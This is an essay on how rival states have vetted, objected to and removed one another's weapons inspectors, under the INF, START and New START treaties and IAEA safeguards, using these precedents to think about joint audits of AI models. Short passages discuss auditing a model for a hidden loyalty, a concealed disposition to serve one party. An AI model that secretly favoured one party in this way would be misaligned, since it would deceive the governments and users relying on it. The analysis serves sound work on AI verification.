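# Joint inspection by mutually distrustful states: arms control precedents and the auditing of AI models

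## How rival states came to inspect each other

In arms control, an on-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to a missile base, factory or nuclear plant to find out whether its owner is keeping an agreement. The state that sends the inspectors is the inspecting party, and the state whose site or object they examine is the inspected party. Technical papers often call them the monitor and the host. Inspection is one part of verification, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an agreement. That process ends with a political judgement, since the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt.

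States get most of their evidence of each other's treaty compliance from national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other ways of watching another state without entering it. The United States and Russia would run these for ordinary intelligence even if they had no treaties to check. Inspectors can enter only where a treaty lets them in. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the US inspection agency, recounts that American negotiators proposed such visits to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years before they became common. The test-ban talks that ended in 1963 show why the United States kept asking for inspections and why the Soviet Union kept refusing.

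### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air or under the sea were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A bomb that went off deep enough underground released no debris, and satellite photographs could not establish what had happened. The only remaining evidence was seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

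Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the one criterion that the experts of 1958 accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement of the ground should be upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should be downward at at least some stations. When the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement, so the event stays unidentified and someone would have to inspect the site.

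In February 1960 American negotiators proposed a yearly quota of inspections, probably 30 percent of the unidentified seismic events above a set size, which they estimated at about twenty visits to the Soviet Union. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By August 1962 American research suggested that only 10 to 15 events of that size would go unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. A 30 percent quota would then have meant three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. But the United States had by then dropped the size limit, so smaller events would have counted too.

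Late in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had hinted at accepting two to four. President Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). By April the Soviets were offering three and the Americans wanted seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

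Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. That seems right for the Soviet figure but only partly right for the American one, which began as a share of a scientific estimate. The estimates, however, were poor. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be approximately zero.

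Moscow objected to the visitors themselves. Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American diplomatic record. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had seen photographs of airfields and factories, but they did not show what the factories produced. He meant that a state could always conceal what mattered. Thompson thought Khrushchev feared the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks.

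The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow negotiations records that Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether on 15 July 1963. Ten days later the three governments initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground. Seismologists reached the monitoring standard that Washington had wanted by the end of the 1960s, too late for the 1963 negotiations.

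### What satellites left open

The Soviet–American agreements of the 1970s mostly covered things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Satellites could not count warheads, because one missile can carry several and its nose cone hides them. *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct*, a Defense One article by two former directors of the US inspection agency, argues that deployed warheads cannot be counted without inspectors on site.

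They have an interest in the matter, but later events support them. After Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sending data, the United States had to rely on national technical means. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any large scale during 2024, but it could not rule out that Russia had gone over the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

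The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a missile that the two sides agreed to ban in 1987. Long-range missiles remained legal, and a permitted missile could have a stage that looked, from the outside, like a stage of a banned one. A photograph of a closed container leaving the plant could not show which it held. The United States therefore stationed up to 30 inspectors at the plant around the clock, and the Soviet Union did the same at a former missile-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

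### States that send their own inspectors

Inspection between states has taken two basic forms. In one, states send their own nationals to inspect each other. Each party draws its teams from an inspector list, a list of names it has given to the other side. The inspected party may formally reject a person on that list, which is called an objection. Officials of the inspected party, called the in-country escort, accompany the team throughout its stay.

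A modest precedent came in September 1986, when the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European states agreed in Stockholm to let four-person teams observe one another's large military exercises. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987. Under the treaty that followed, the United States and the Soviet Union had the right to conduct more than 340 inspections in the first full year.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* puts the total at 2,692 missiles. Between 1 July 1988 and 31 May 2001, the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the State Department's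 *Fact Sheet* (2001).

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads. The parties counted warheads by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile or bomber. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1994. Between March and June 1995, inspectors checked the declared figures at 72 former Soviet and 35 American facilities, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)*. The treaty expired in December 2009.

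New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of an attributed number, and it allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The first American team arrived in Russia in April 2011. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026.

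### An international inspectorate

In the other form, an international body sends its own staff. The main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards, which are measures to check that they are not diverting nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants to weapons. Inspections under the treaty began in the early 1970s and continue today. The treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though all five have voluntarily opened some civil plants to the agency.

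An IAEA inspector is an international civil servant, but the inspected state may care about the inspector's nationality. The agency therefore designates each inspector by name for a particular state. The state must accept the designation, which can be withdrawn.

Reciprocal inspection and inspection by an international agency give the inspected party different reasons to cooperate. An American base commander who obstructed a Russian team could expect Russian officers to obstruct the next American team. A state under IAEA safeguards sends no inspectors in return, so the pressure on it has to come from the agency's member governments.

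### Two fears that pull against each other

In either form, the inspecting party fears deception, such as a false count, a decoy, or a locked room with the real object in it, and the inspected party fears espionage. Both governments organised their inspection work with espionage in mind. The Pentagon set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to send American inspectors abroad and to escort Soviet inspectors at home. One of the agency's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence, and the head of the FBI chose him.

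A rule that eases one of these fears tends to make the other worse. In the 1962 correspondence, Khrushchev worried that inspectors would spy on the way to a suspected test site. Kennedy answered that the United States would accept any reasonable security measure during the journey, provided the inspectors could satisfy themselves that they had arrived at the intended place. The less they saw of the route, the harder it would be to confirm their location. New START involved a similar trade-off when inspectors counted warheads. The inspected party could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the number remained evident, and the inspecting party had to accept not seeing under the covers.

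Daley takes the general form of this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

Each side may distrust the instruments used in an inspection. Suppose inspectors want to use a radiation detector to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. If they bring the detector, the inspected party will suspect that it records more than they admit, and if the inspected party supplies it, the inspectors will suspect that it gives whatever answer its owner wants. Authentication is how the inspecting party gains confidence that an instrument is genuine and reports correctly. Certification is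 how the inspected party gains confidence that the instrument is safe to use and will not leak its secrets. The detector's raw readings may also be secret, because they can reveal how the warhead is built. Designers have therefore proposed an information barrier, which is a set of technology and procedures that lets a measurement use secret data but shows the inspecting party only an agreed, non-secret result, such as a green or red light.

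A few inspection devices place little burden on either side. A tamper-indicating seal, for example, is uniquely identifiable and shows whether anyone has opened a container or an instrument since the last visit, without disclosing anything about the contents. Most of what inspectors want to know requires the inspected state to disclose more.

### Why these precedents matter for AI

Governments that compete over AI may want assurances from each other that neither would accept on trust, and rivals have the longest record of obtaining such assurances in arms control. Daley considers an American–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs and finds a difficulty familiar from arms control. The same data centre may serve commercial, intelligence and military work, so anyone who inspects one kind of work learns about the others. A joint audit, in which teams from rival governments examine one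 AI model under agreed rules, would be more intrusive. Its most demanding purpose would be to look for a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition in the model to serve a particular person, group or state. Two governments that meant to rely on the same model would each have reason to check whether it secretly favoured the other. The teams might need access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves, and those numbers are enough to copy it. An auditor who got away with the weights would have the model itself, a risk that counting warheads does not carry, and this is one reason to doubt how far the analogy with missiles holds.

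## Rejecting a named inspector under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties

Before inspectors traveled, the inspected party could guard against spies by reviewing the other side's inspector list. Its right to reject a name depended on the treaty and on the inspector's job. INF, START I and New START all provided for visiting teams, which usually spent a day or two at a site. INF and START I also provided for resident inspectors at missile plants, such as the Americans at Votkinsk. These residents, called monitors in START I, were listed separately, and a state could reject them much more easily than visiting inspectors.

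### From a proposed name to a visa

START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each government list up to 400 visiting inspectors and 300 resident monitors, plus any number of aircrew. For each person, the government gave the full name, including a Russian's patronymic, the date and place of birth, and the passport number if available. It did not have to give a rank, employer or profession.

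The other government had 20 days to accept or object to each name. It then had to issue visas to the people it had accepted. For the first lists the deadline was 25 days after the treaty entered into force, and for later additions it was 30 days after notice of the change. The visas had to be valid for at least 24 months, and their holders could use them only for treaty work. For a short-notice visit, the inspecting government sent the names of the team members, all of whom the inspected party had already vetted, at least 16 hours before the team landed.

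This order of events was probably meant to protect surprise. If background checks had begun only when a team announced itself, the host country would have had weeks to hide things at the base. None of the official commentaries gives this reason, but the deadlines fit it. The first START I visas were due on day 25, and the first inspections could begin on day 45. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the INF Treaty to the Senate with an official commentary, a party that delayed an inspection by failing to complete the paperwork would be violating the treaty.

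The FBI checked the backgrounds of the Soviet nominees. The official American commentary on START I, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains the numerical limits largely by this work. Lists of 400 and 300 gave each side enough people while keeping the checks manageable. A party could also change its START I lists only once every 21 days, adding at most 30 visiting inspectors and 25 residents each time. New START allowed 30 new inspectors every 45 days, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Under INF, a party could amend its lists as often as it wished, as long as no list held more than 200 people.

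### Grounds for objection

Under the INF Treaty, a government could object to a proposed resident inspector within 20 days because it found the person unacceptable, and the name then came off the list. The White House told the Senate that there was "no initial right of refusal" for visiting inspectors. The receiving government still had to reply within 20 days, but more to acknowledge the name than to decide on it.

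The inspected party had another way to keep a visitor out. A later paragraph of the same section required the inspecting party to remove anyone who, in the inspected party's judgement, had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory. The same applied to anyone it had ever expelled. Crimes in an allied country that hosted the missiles, or expulsion by that country, also counted. According to the commentary, a government could invoke this paragraph before the person had joined any inspection. In effect, INF did allow objections to proposed visitors on specific grounds.

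Under the ground concerning crimes, the inspected party could reject a person if it determined that they had committed an offence, even without a charge or conviction. START I relied instead on events that leave a record. A state could object to a proposed visiting inspector only if the person was under indictment on its territory, or if it had convicted or expelled the person. A state could still abuse this rule, because its own prosecutors decided whom to indict, but a false indictment takes more effort and is easier to expose than an unsupported claim.

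Neither treaty let a state reject a visiting inspector merely on suspicion of spying. This mattered in practice because inspection agencies recruited people who knew the other side's forces. Harahan writes that some of the first American inspectors, and the inspection agency's first director, Roland Lajoie, had served as military attachés in the Soviet Union. An attaché's ordinary duties include reporting on the host country's armed forces. The Soviet Union could have refused such an officer as a resident at Votkinsk without explanation, but it could have kept him off a visiting team only for an offence, a breach of the inspection rules or an earlier expulsion.

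New START kept START I's grounds for objection and added one, which let a party object to anyone it had previously had removed from the list for violating the inspection rules. This closed a gap in START I, which let a state send an inspector home for breaking the rules but, read literally, did not let it refuse the same person if the inspecting party nominated them again. New START had no list of residents, because it did not provide for permanent monitoring of factories.

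| | INF (1987) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of visiting inspectors on the list | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Maximum number of residents on the list | 200 | 300 | No such list |
| Limit on new visiting inspectors | None beyond the size of the list | 30 every 21 days | 30 every 45 days |
| Grounds against a proposed visiting inspector | Crime, expulsion or breach of inspection rules | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or earlier removal for breach of inspection rules |
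| Grounds against a proposed resident | Any | Any | No such list |
| Grounds against proposed aircrew | Same as for visiting inspectors | Any | Any |

### Recall after acceptance

All three treaties let the inspected party demand the removal of an inspector it had already accepted and given a visa. It could do so on the criminal or expulsion grounds, or because the person had broken the inspection rules. The inspecting party then had to bring the person home and delete the name from the inspector list. INF required the inspected party to give notice once it found that one of these grounds applied. START I and New START only allowed it to give notice, so it could overlook a minor matter.

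The inspected party itself decided whether an inspector had committed a breach, and the recall clauses provide no appeal. A government could have abused this power by treating an awkward question or an unwelcome measurement as a breach, but the threat of retaliation in kind probably discouraged that.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* offered a milder remedy. If an inspector broke a rule, the in-country escort could tell the team leader, who had to prevent it from happening again. If they could not settle the matter on site, the escort could write a complaint into the inspection report and the team leader could add a reply. The team had the same right to complain about the escort.

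Aircrew became easier to remove. Under START I, a state that had accepted a pilot needed one of the specific grounds to have him recalled, but under New START it could decide at any point that he was unacceptable.

### Immunity and citizenship

Recall mattered more because the inspected party could not arrest an inspector. START I gave inspectors, residents and aircrew the same personal inviolability and immunity from prosecution that diplomats have under the Vienna Convention of 1961, and it gave their papers and correspondence the same protection. Only the inspecting party could waive an individual's immunity, and it had to do so expressly. The protocol provided for waivers where immunity would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the treaty. After inspectors went home, they kept their immunity for their official acts.

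An inspected party that caught an inspector stealing secrets could therefore send him away but could not try him unless the inspector's government agreed. This was a real disadvantage for the inspected party, but allowing trials without that consent would have been worse for the inspections, because a government could have jailed an inspector whose findings it disliked, or threatened to.

Inspectors had immunity but still had to respect local law, stay out of the country's internal affairs and do no business for personal profit. If the inspected party thought that someone had abused a privilege, the two governments consulted to establish whether they had. START I made the inspecting party responsible for preventing a repeat of any confirmed abuse, whereas INF had left prevention to joint consultation. Consulting was slower than a recall, which needed only the inspected party's own finding.

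START I also protected residents' living quarters and most of their offices, treating them like diplomatic premises. The START I *Article-by-Article Analysis* records that the negotiators agreed to extend this protection to adjoining attics and basements. They excluded the operations centre because the escorts had a right to enter it.

All three treaties required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting party. The official commentaries state the rule but give no reason for it. One likely purpose is accountability, since a single government is responsible for each inspector and can order them home. The rule also prevented either side from filling gaps in its expertise with foreign specialists, so the United States could not have put a British weapons scientist on its list.

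### Why residents were easier to refuse

The START I *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that visiting inspectors raised less counter-intelligence concern than resident inspectors because they spent less time in the country and could move around less. Under the INF Treaty, for example, resident inspectors could, with permission, travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant in their free time. A visiting team had 24 hours at a site, or 32 if the escort agreed, and then went straight back to the airport or on to another inspection.

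This is the American account, and Soviet negotiators may have had other reasons. It also fits some cases better than others. Inspectors who watched the destruction of missiles counted as visitors, yet START I provided for replacing them when the work at one site lasted more than three weeks. A long stay did not by itself let the inspected state refuse an inspector at its discretion.

The rule for aircrew is harder to explain. Both START treaties let the inspected party refuse them for any reason, even though under New START they stayed at the point of entry while the inspectors went to the site, and so saw less than anyone else on the plane. INF capped aircrew at 200 and gave no general right to refuse them. START I removed the cap, because personnel turned over quickly in the US Military Airlift Command, and introduced discretionary refusal. New START also had no cap and kept discretionary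 refusal. There are two possible explanations, though both are inferences. The parties may have accepted the right to refuse in exchange for an unlimited list, or neither side may have minded losing a pilot it could replace with another.

That second idea might extend to inspectors, but the list sizes alone do not support it. It would mean that a treaty can safely allow discretionary refusal where the pool is large, but has to restrict it where the inspecting party depends on particular people. INF treated its two inspector lists differently even though each allowed 200 names, and START I's two pools of 400 and 300 were both large.

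The theory is more plausible given each pool's workload. A full list had between six and seven people for each of the 30 resident posts at Votkinsk. The visiting inspectors had the right to inspect 130 Soviet sites in the first 60 days of inspections. Harahan reports that the American agency had identified 200 inspectors by mid-March 1988, organised in 20 teams. Teams of ten would have used up the whole list, and each would have had to cover six or seven sites for every site to be visited. If the Soviet Union had been free to refuse 50 of those inspectors and had done so, the remaining 15 teams would have had almost nine sites each.

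The leaders of those teams were harder to replace than one would expect from the numbers. Lajoie interviewed and chose each of the 20 himself. Most had at least 15 years of service, spoke Russian and had commanded small units. Their teams would be out of direct contact with Washington during inspections, so he wanted people whose judgement he could trust. If the Soviet government had been free to reject any inspector, it could have concentrated its refusals on these leaders. This is a plausible second reason why the negotiators protected visiting inspectors, but none of the official commentaries mentions it.

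### Whether objections could stop inspections

Under New START, a state could achieve little by removing ordinary inspectors one at a time. The inspecting party could add 30 names to its list every 45 days, or about 240 a year. It was allowed 18 inspections a year with at most ten inspectors each, so it had at most 180 places to fill. Even if the inspected party had found grounds to remove every inspector after a single visit, the inspecting party could have sent a completely new team each time.

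Suppose instead that Russia had found grounds to reject 60 listed Americans in every 45-day period, a rate clearly too high for routine vetting. With 30 replacements each time, a full American list of 300 would have shrunk by 30 per period. After eight periods, almost a year, it would still have held 60 people, enough for six full teams. The treaty allowed only one inspection at a time.

Rejecting an inspector to cause delay would not have helped the inspected party much. Under START I, replacing an inspector could take about seven weeks, because the inspecting party might have had to wait 21 days for its next permitted change to the list and another 30 for a visa. But it had hundreds of other inspectors on the list and could use them in the meantime.

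The size of the pool protected inspections only because the inspected party needed a ground for each objection. A state that could refuse anyone could have rejected the 240 new names as well, and a longer list would not have helped.

They would give much less protection if the work required a rare skill. Suppose that each of the 18 visits needs two specialists and that only 15 citizens of the inspecting party qualify. The specialists must then make 36 trips a year, or 2.4 each. If the inspected party removes five of them, the other ten must make 3.6 trips each, and if it removes ten, the remaining five must make 7.2. If it removes fourteen, only one specialist is left and no visit can go ahead, although the list may still contain 300 names. The right to add 240 people a year does not help until some of them have learned the skill, and the citizenship rule prevents the inspecting party from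 hiring foreign specialists.

Much then depends on the standard for objection. Under New START's rule for inspectors, the inspected party could reject each of the fourteen only for an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion or a breach of the rules. If START I's rule for residents applied, it would just have to declare them unacceptable. Even removing the three best could make every later visit less searching without reducing the number of visits. The lists did not give professions, but in a field of 15 people both governments would probably know who the best were. Iran's removal of experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023 raised the same worry, and auditors with the skill to examine an AI model for hidden loyalties may be just as scarce.

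American missile inspectors came from a larger pool. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people to draw on when it set up its inspection agency, according to Harahan, but the agency soon had to press the armed services to release more Russian linguists and missile specialists. Under the INF Treaty, at least two members of each team had to speak the inspected party's language, so 20 teams needed at least 40 speakers.

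### The public record

There is little evidence of actual objections. Harahan's chapters on the preparations of 1988 do not mention any inspector whom either side rejected or expelled. That is weak evidence that there were none, because governments sent notices of objection through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the official channel for treaty messages, and the clauses on inspector lists did not require either side to publish the notices. Rejecting a nominee would also not have changed the number of inspections, because someone else would have gone instead.

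Objections to named inspectors never stopped INF inspections, since both sides kept carrying them out until 2001. When New START inspections failed to resume in 2022, the two governments were arguing over visas and travel for Russian teams in general, not over particular inspectors.

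## Accepting and removing IAEA inspectors

Under the American–Russian treaties, a government needed a specific ground to reject an inspector, but a state under IAEA safeguards can refuse anyone the agency proposes, or later remove an inspector it has accepted, without giving a reason. Iran used this right in 2007, 2010 and 2023, and the agency said the 2023 removals seriously damaged its work.

The right reflects the voluntary basis of the whole system. The IAEA has told its members that it cannot carry out safeguards in a state without that state's consent, and that joining the agency does not count as consent. A government has to negotiate a separate safeguards agreement and then agree to each inspector individually.

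### From proposal to designation

The agency published its model safeguards agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, part of its "information circular" series. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text. Iran's agreement, INFCIRC/214, has practically the same rules on inspectors (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974).

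The Director General, who heads the agency, proposes an inspector by sending the government the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it does, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that country, and the government must issue any necessary visa "as quickly as possible". Because the agency "shall secure the consent" of the government, it cannot treat silence as acceptance. The only exception is for the first inspections under a new agreement, when the agency can designate inspectors temporarily if the normal procedure takes too long.

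If a government objects to an inspector the IAEA proposes, the agency must propose someone else. The government may object when it first receives the name or "at any other time after a designation has been made", and it does not have to give a reason. It could object to an inspector's nationality or reputation for finding problems.

The agency's letters also reveal more than a START I inspector list did. They give each candidate's grade and qualifications, so a government that wanted to remove the agency's centrifuge experts could identify them. A day or a week before an announced visit, depending on the type of inspection, the government receives the names of the inspectors who are coming. Iran's agreement does not rule out an objection at that stage.

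The agreement contains a check on abuse. If a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, "with a view to its taking appropriate action". The agreement does not define appropriate action or specify how many refusals count as repeated. The clause works best against a state that accepts too few inspectors. A state that refuses senior inspectors and accepts an equal number of junior ones can argue, much as Iran later did, that the agency still has enough people for every visit, so its refusals have not impeded inspections.

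The Additional Protocol made a state's silence count as acceptance of an inspector. The protocol is a supplementary agreement, based on a 1997 model, that gives the agency wider access to information and places. After the Board approves an official as an inspector, the Director General notifies the state. The official is designated unless the state rejects him or her within three months of receiving the notice. To prevent disputes about lost letters, the protocol treats the notice as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail. Once asked for a visa, the state has a month to issue one that allows multiple entries and lasts at least a year.

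A government that has accepted the protocol therefore cannot keep an inspector out by leaving letters unanswered. It can still reject the inspector in writing, or ask the agency to withdraw the designation later. The new rule can also make the agency wait longer for a refusal, because a state has three months to object instead of 30 days.

The protocol would have made little difference in Iran's case. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. All three removals fell outside those periods. Iran also stated its objections openly each time, so a rule that treats silence as acceptance would not have helped.

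### Iran's removals

In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw the designations of a group of inspectors. Iranian officials put the number at 38. The agency reacted mildly in public. In *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007), its spokesperson called the details of designation confidential and said that enough inspectors remained for the agency to do its work.

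On 10 June 2010, the day after another round of Security Council sanctions, Iran objected in writing to two inspectors. Iranian officials accused them of falsely reporting that equipment had gone missing from a laboratory in Tehran. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA expressed full confidence in both inspectors' professionalism and impartiality and called its latest report on Iran "fully accurate".

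In 2010, Iran removed inspectors over something they had reported. An inspector who expects an unwelcome finding to end their work in a country has a reason to tone it down. No public evidence suggests that any IAEA inspector did so, but the model agreement does not protect inspectors from this pressure, whereas New START gave its inspectors some protection by limiting the grounds for removal.

The third removal was the most serious. In mid-September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi, the agency's Director General, said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. They had worked at its enrichment plants, where centrifuges raise the concentration of the uranium isotope used in both reactors and bombs. He accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted"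 the step but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented".

He was probably referring to which inspectors Iran had removed, since Iran had removed inspectors before and the number was not necessarily a record, if the Iranian figure for 2007 is right. In 2007 the agency said it could manage with the inspectors it had left, but in 2023 it said it had lost people with unique knowledge of enrichment.

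### Two readings of the 2023 removals

Iran gave a political reason and a legal one for removing the inspectors. That week, more than 60 countries had criticised Iran's lack of cooperation with the IAEA, and Western governments had threatened a new resolution at the agency's Board. Axios reported that a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry called the removals a response to the "misuse" of the Board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany for their own political purposes.

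Iran set out its legal argument in a March 2024 note, which the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Iran argued that its agreement allowed it to object to an inspector at any time, and denied that doing so had affected inspections even indirectly. The agency still had 120 designated inspectors for Iran, including 14 new ones whom Iran had accepted since the removals. Iran complained that Grossi's condemnation was unprofessional and that others had politicised the matter, but it did not accuse the removed inspectors of any misconduct.

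Iran has the stronger argument on the narrow legal question, and Grossi largely conceded the point. He appealed instead to the cooperation that should exist between Iran and the agency. The agreement does require Iran to cooperate and to take the steps needed for inspectors to work effectively, and a tribunal might read those duties as a limit on Iran's right to object to inspectors. But the right is explicit and unconditional, so the case for such a limit would be hard to win.

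It is harder to judge how much damage the removals did. Iran's figure of 120 counts all the inspectors designated for the country, while Grossi's figure of one third refers to a smaller group of specialists. Citing the 120 would answer Grossi only if those inspectors were roughly interchangeable, and he was saying that they were not.

Later events partly support Iran's position. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in December 2024 Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive safeguards at its Fordow enrichment plant, and that the agency implemented them. When the war of June 2025 began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, about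 98 percent. The remaining inspectors could evidently still measure declared material at declared plants.

Experience probably matters more when something at a plant is not as it should be. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Fordow, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. Someone who had never seen the plant before might have missed that. It is not known whether the replacements overlooked anything similar, and the agency's reports would not show it if they had. Grossi's claim of "direct and severe" harm is plausible, but the agency has not published an example of an inspection that failed because the inspectors Iran removed were absent.

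### The Board's response

In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran reverse the removals immediately, but did not call them illegal. The Board took no action at its meeting that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

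On 5 June 2024 the Board adopted a resolution that called on Iran to reverse its decision on the inspectors. The wording shows how weak the legal position was. The resolution also told Iran to resume giving early notice of new nuclear plants, and the Board called this "a legal obligation for Iran", but it did not say the same about the inspectors. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, replied the next day that Iran's position had not changed and would not change.

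A compromise briefly seemed possible when Grossi visited Tehran on 14 November 2024 and Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran. The agency sent Iran the four names on 12 December, and Iran rejected them on 16 December because, it said, developments before the Board's meeting had compromised the joint efforts. Grossi told the Board in March 2025 that he deeply regretted the refusal (IAEA, 2025).

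Iran seems to have used designations as a bargaining tool. Its 2007 request followed sanctions, its 2023 removals followed public criticism, and its December 2024 refusal followed a resolution. Iran said the last two were reactions to what other governments had done at the agency. The 2010 case is less clear, since the timing fits but Iran's stated complaint was about the inspectors' own report. Removing inspectors is attractive to a government that wants to retaliate because it is legal and quick, and the government can later offer to take them back in exchange for something else.

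The dispute was never resolved. The agency's May 2025 assessment listed the withdrawal of experienced inspectors among the obstacles to verification, according to a Nonpro Archive summary (2025). In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and activities, not the dispute over inspectors. The agency withdrew its whole team after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran has since denied the agency access to most of those sites.

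In June 2026 the Director General's report no longer mentioned the removed inspectors. Neither did the resolution that the Board then adopted, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which demanded information and access. There is no public sign that Iran has reinstated any of the inspectors. In December 2026 Eslami said that the agency had no inspectors in Iran, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

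### Inspectors who also serve a government

States have a serious reason to want a broad right to refuse inspectors, because an inspector who officially works for an international body may actually work for a national intelligence service. The best-documented case comes from Iraq in the 1990s.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so governments lent it theirs and usually kept paying them. It also relied on governments for intelligence, including photographs from American U-2 aircraft. It needed this help because Iraq was hiding a great deal and did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

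From 1996 UNSCOM secretly intercepted Iraqi radio traffic to help its inspectors learn how Iraqi security units were moving and concealing evidence. Its chairman at the time, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, had approved this. In early 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in the video system that UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi sites remotely, and had used it for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. American officials denied that they had used the commission to undermine the Iraqi government.

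For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying. The accusation was partly true, though it was probably also an excuse for obstruction, and many people had dismissed it as one. By the time the reports appeared, UNSCOM had already left Iraq, ahead of American and British air strikes in December 1998, and its inspectors never went back.

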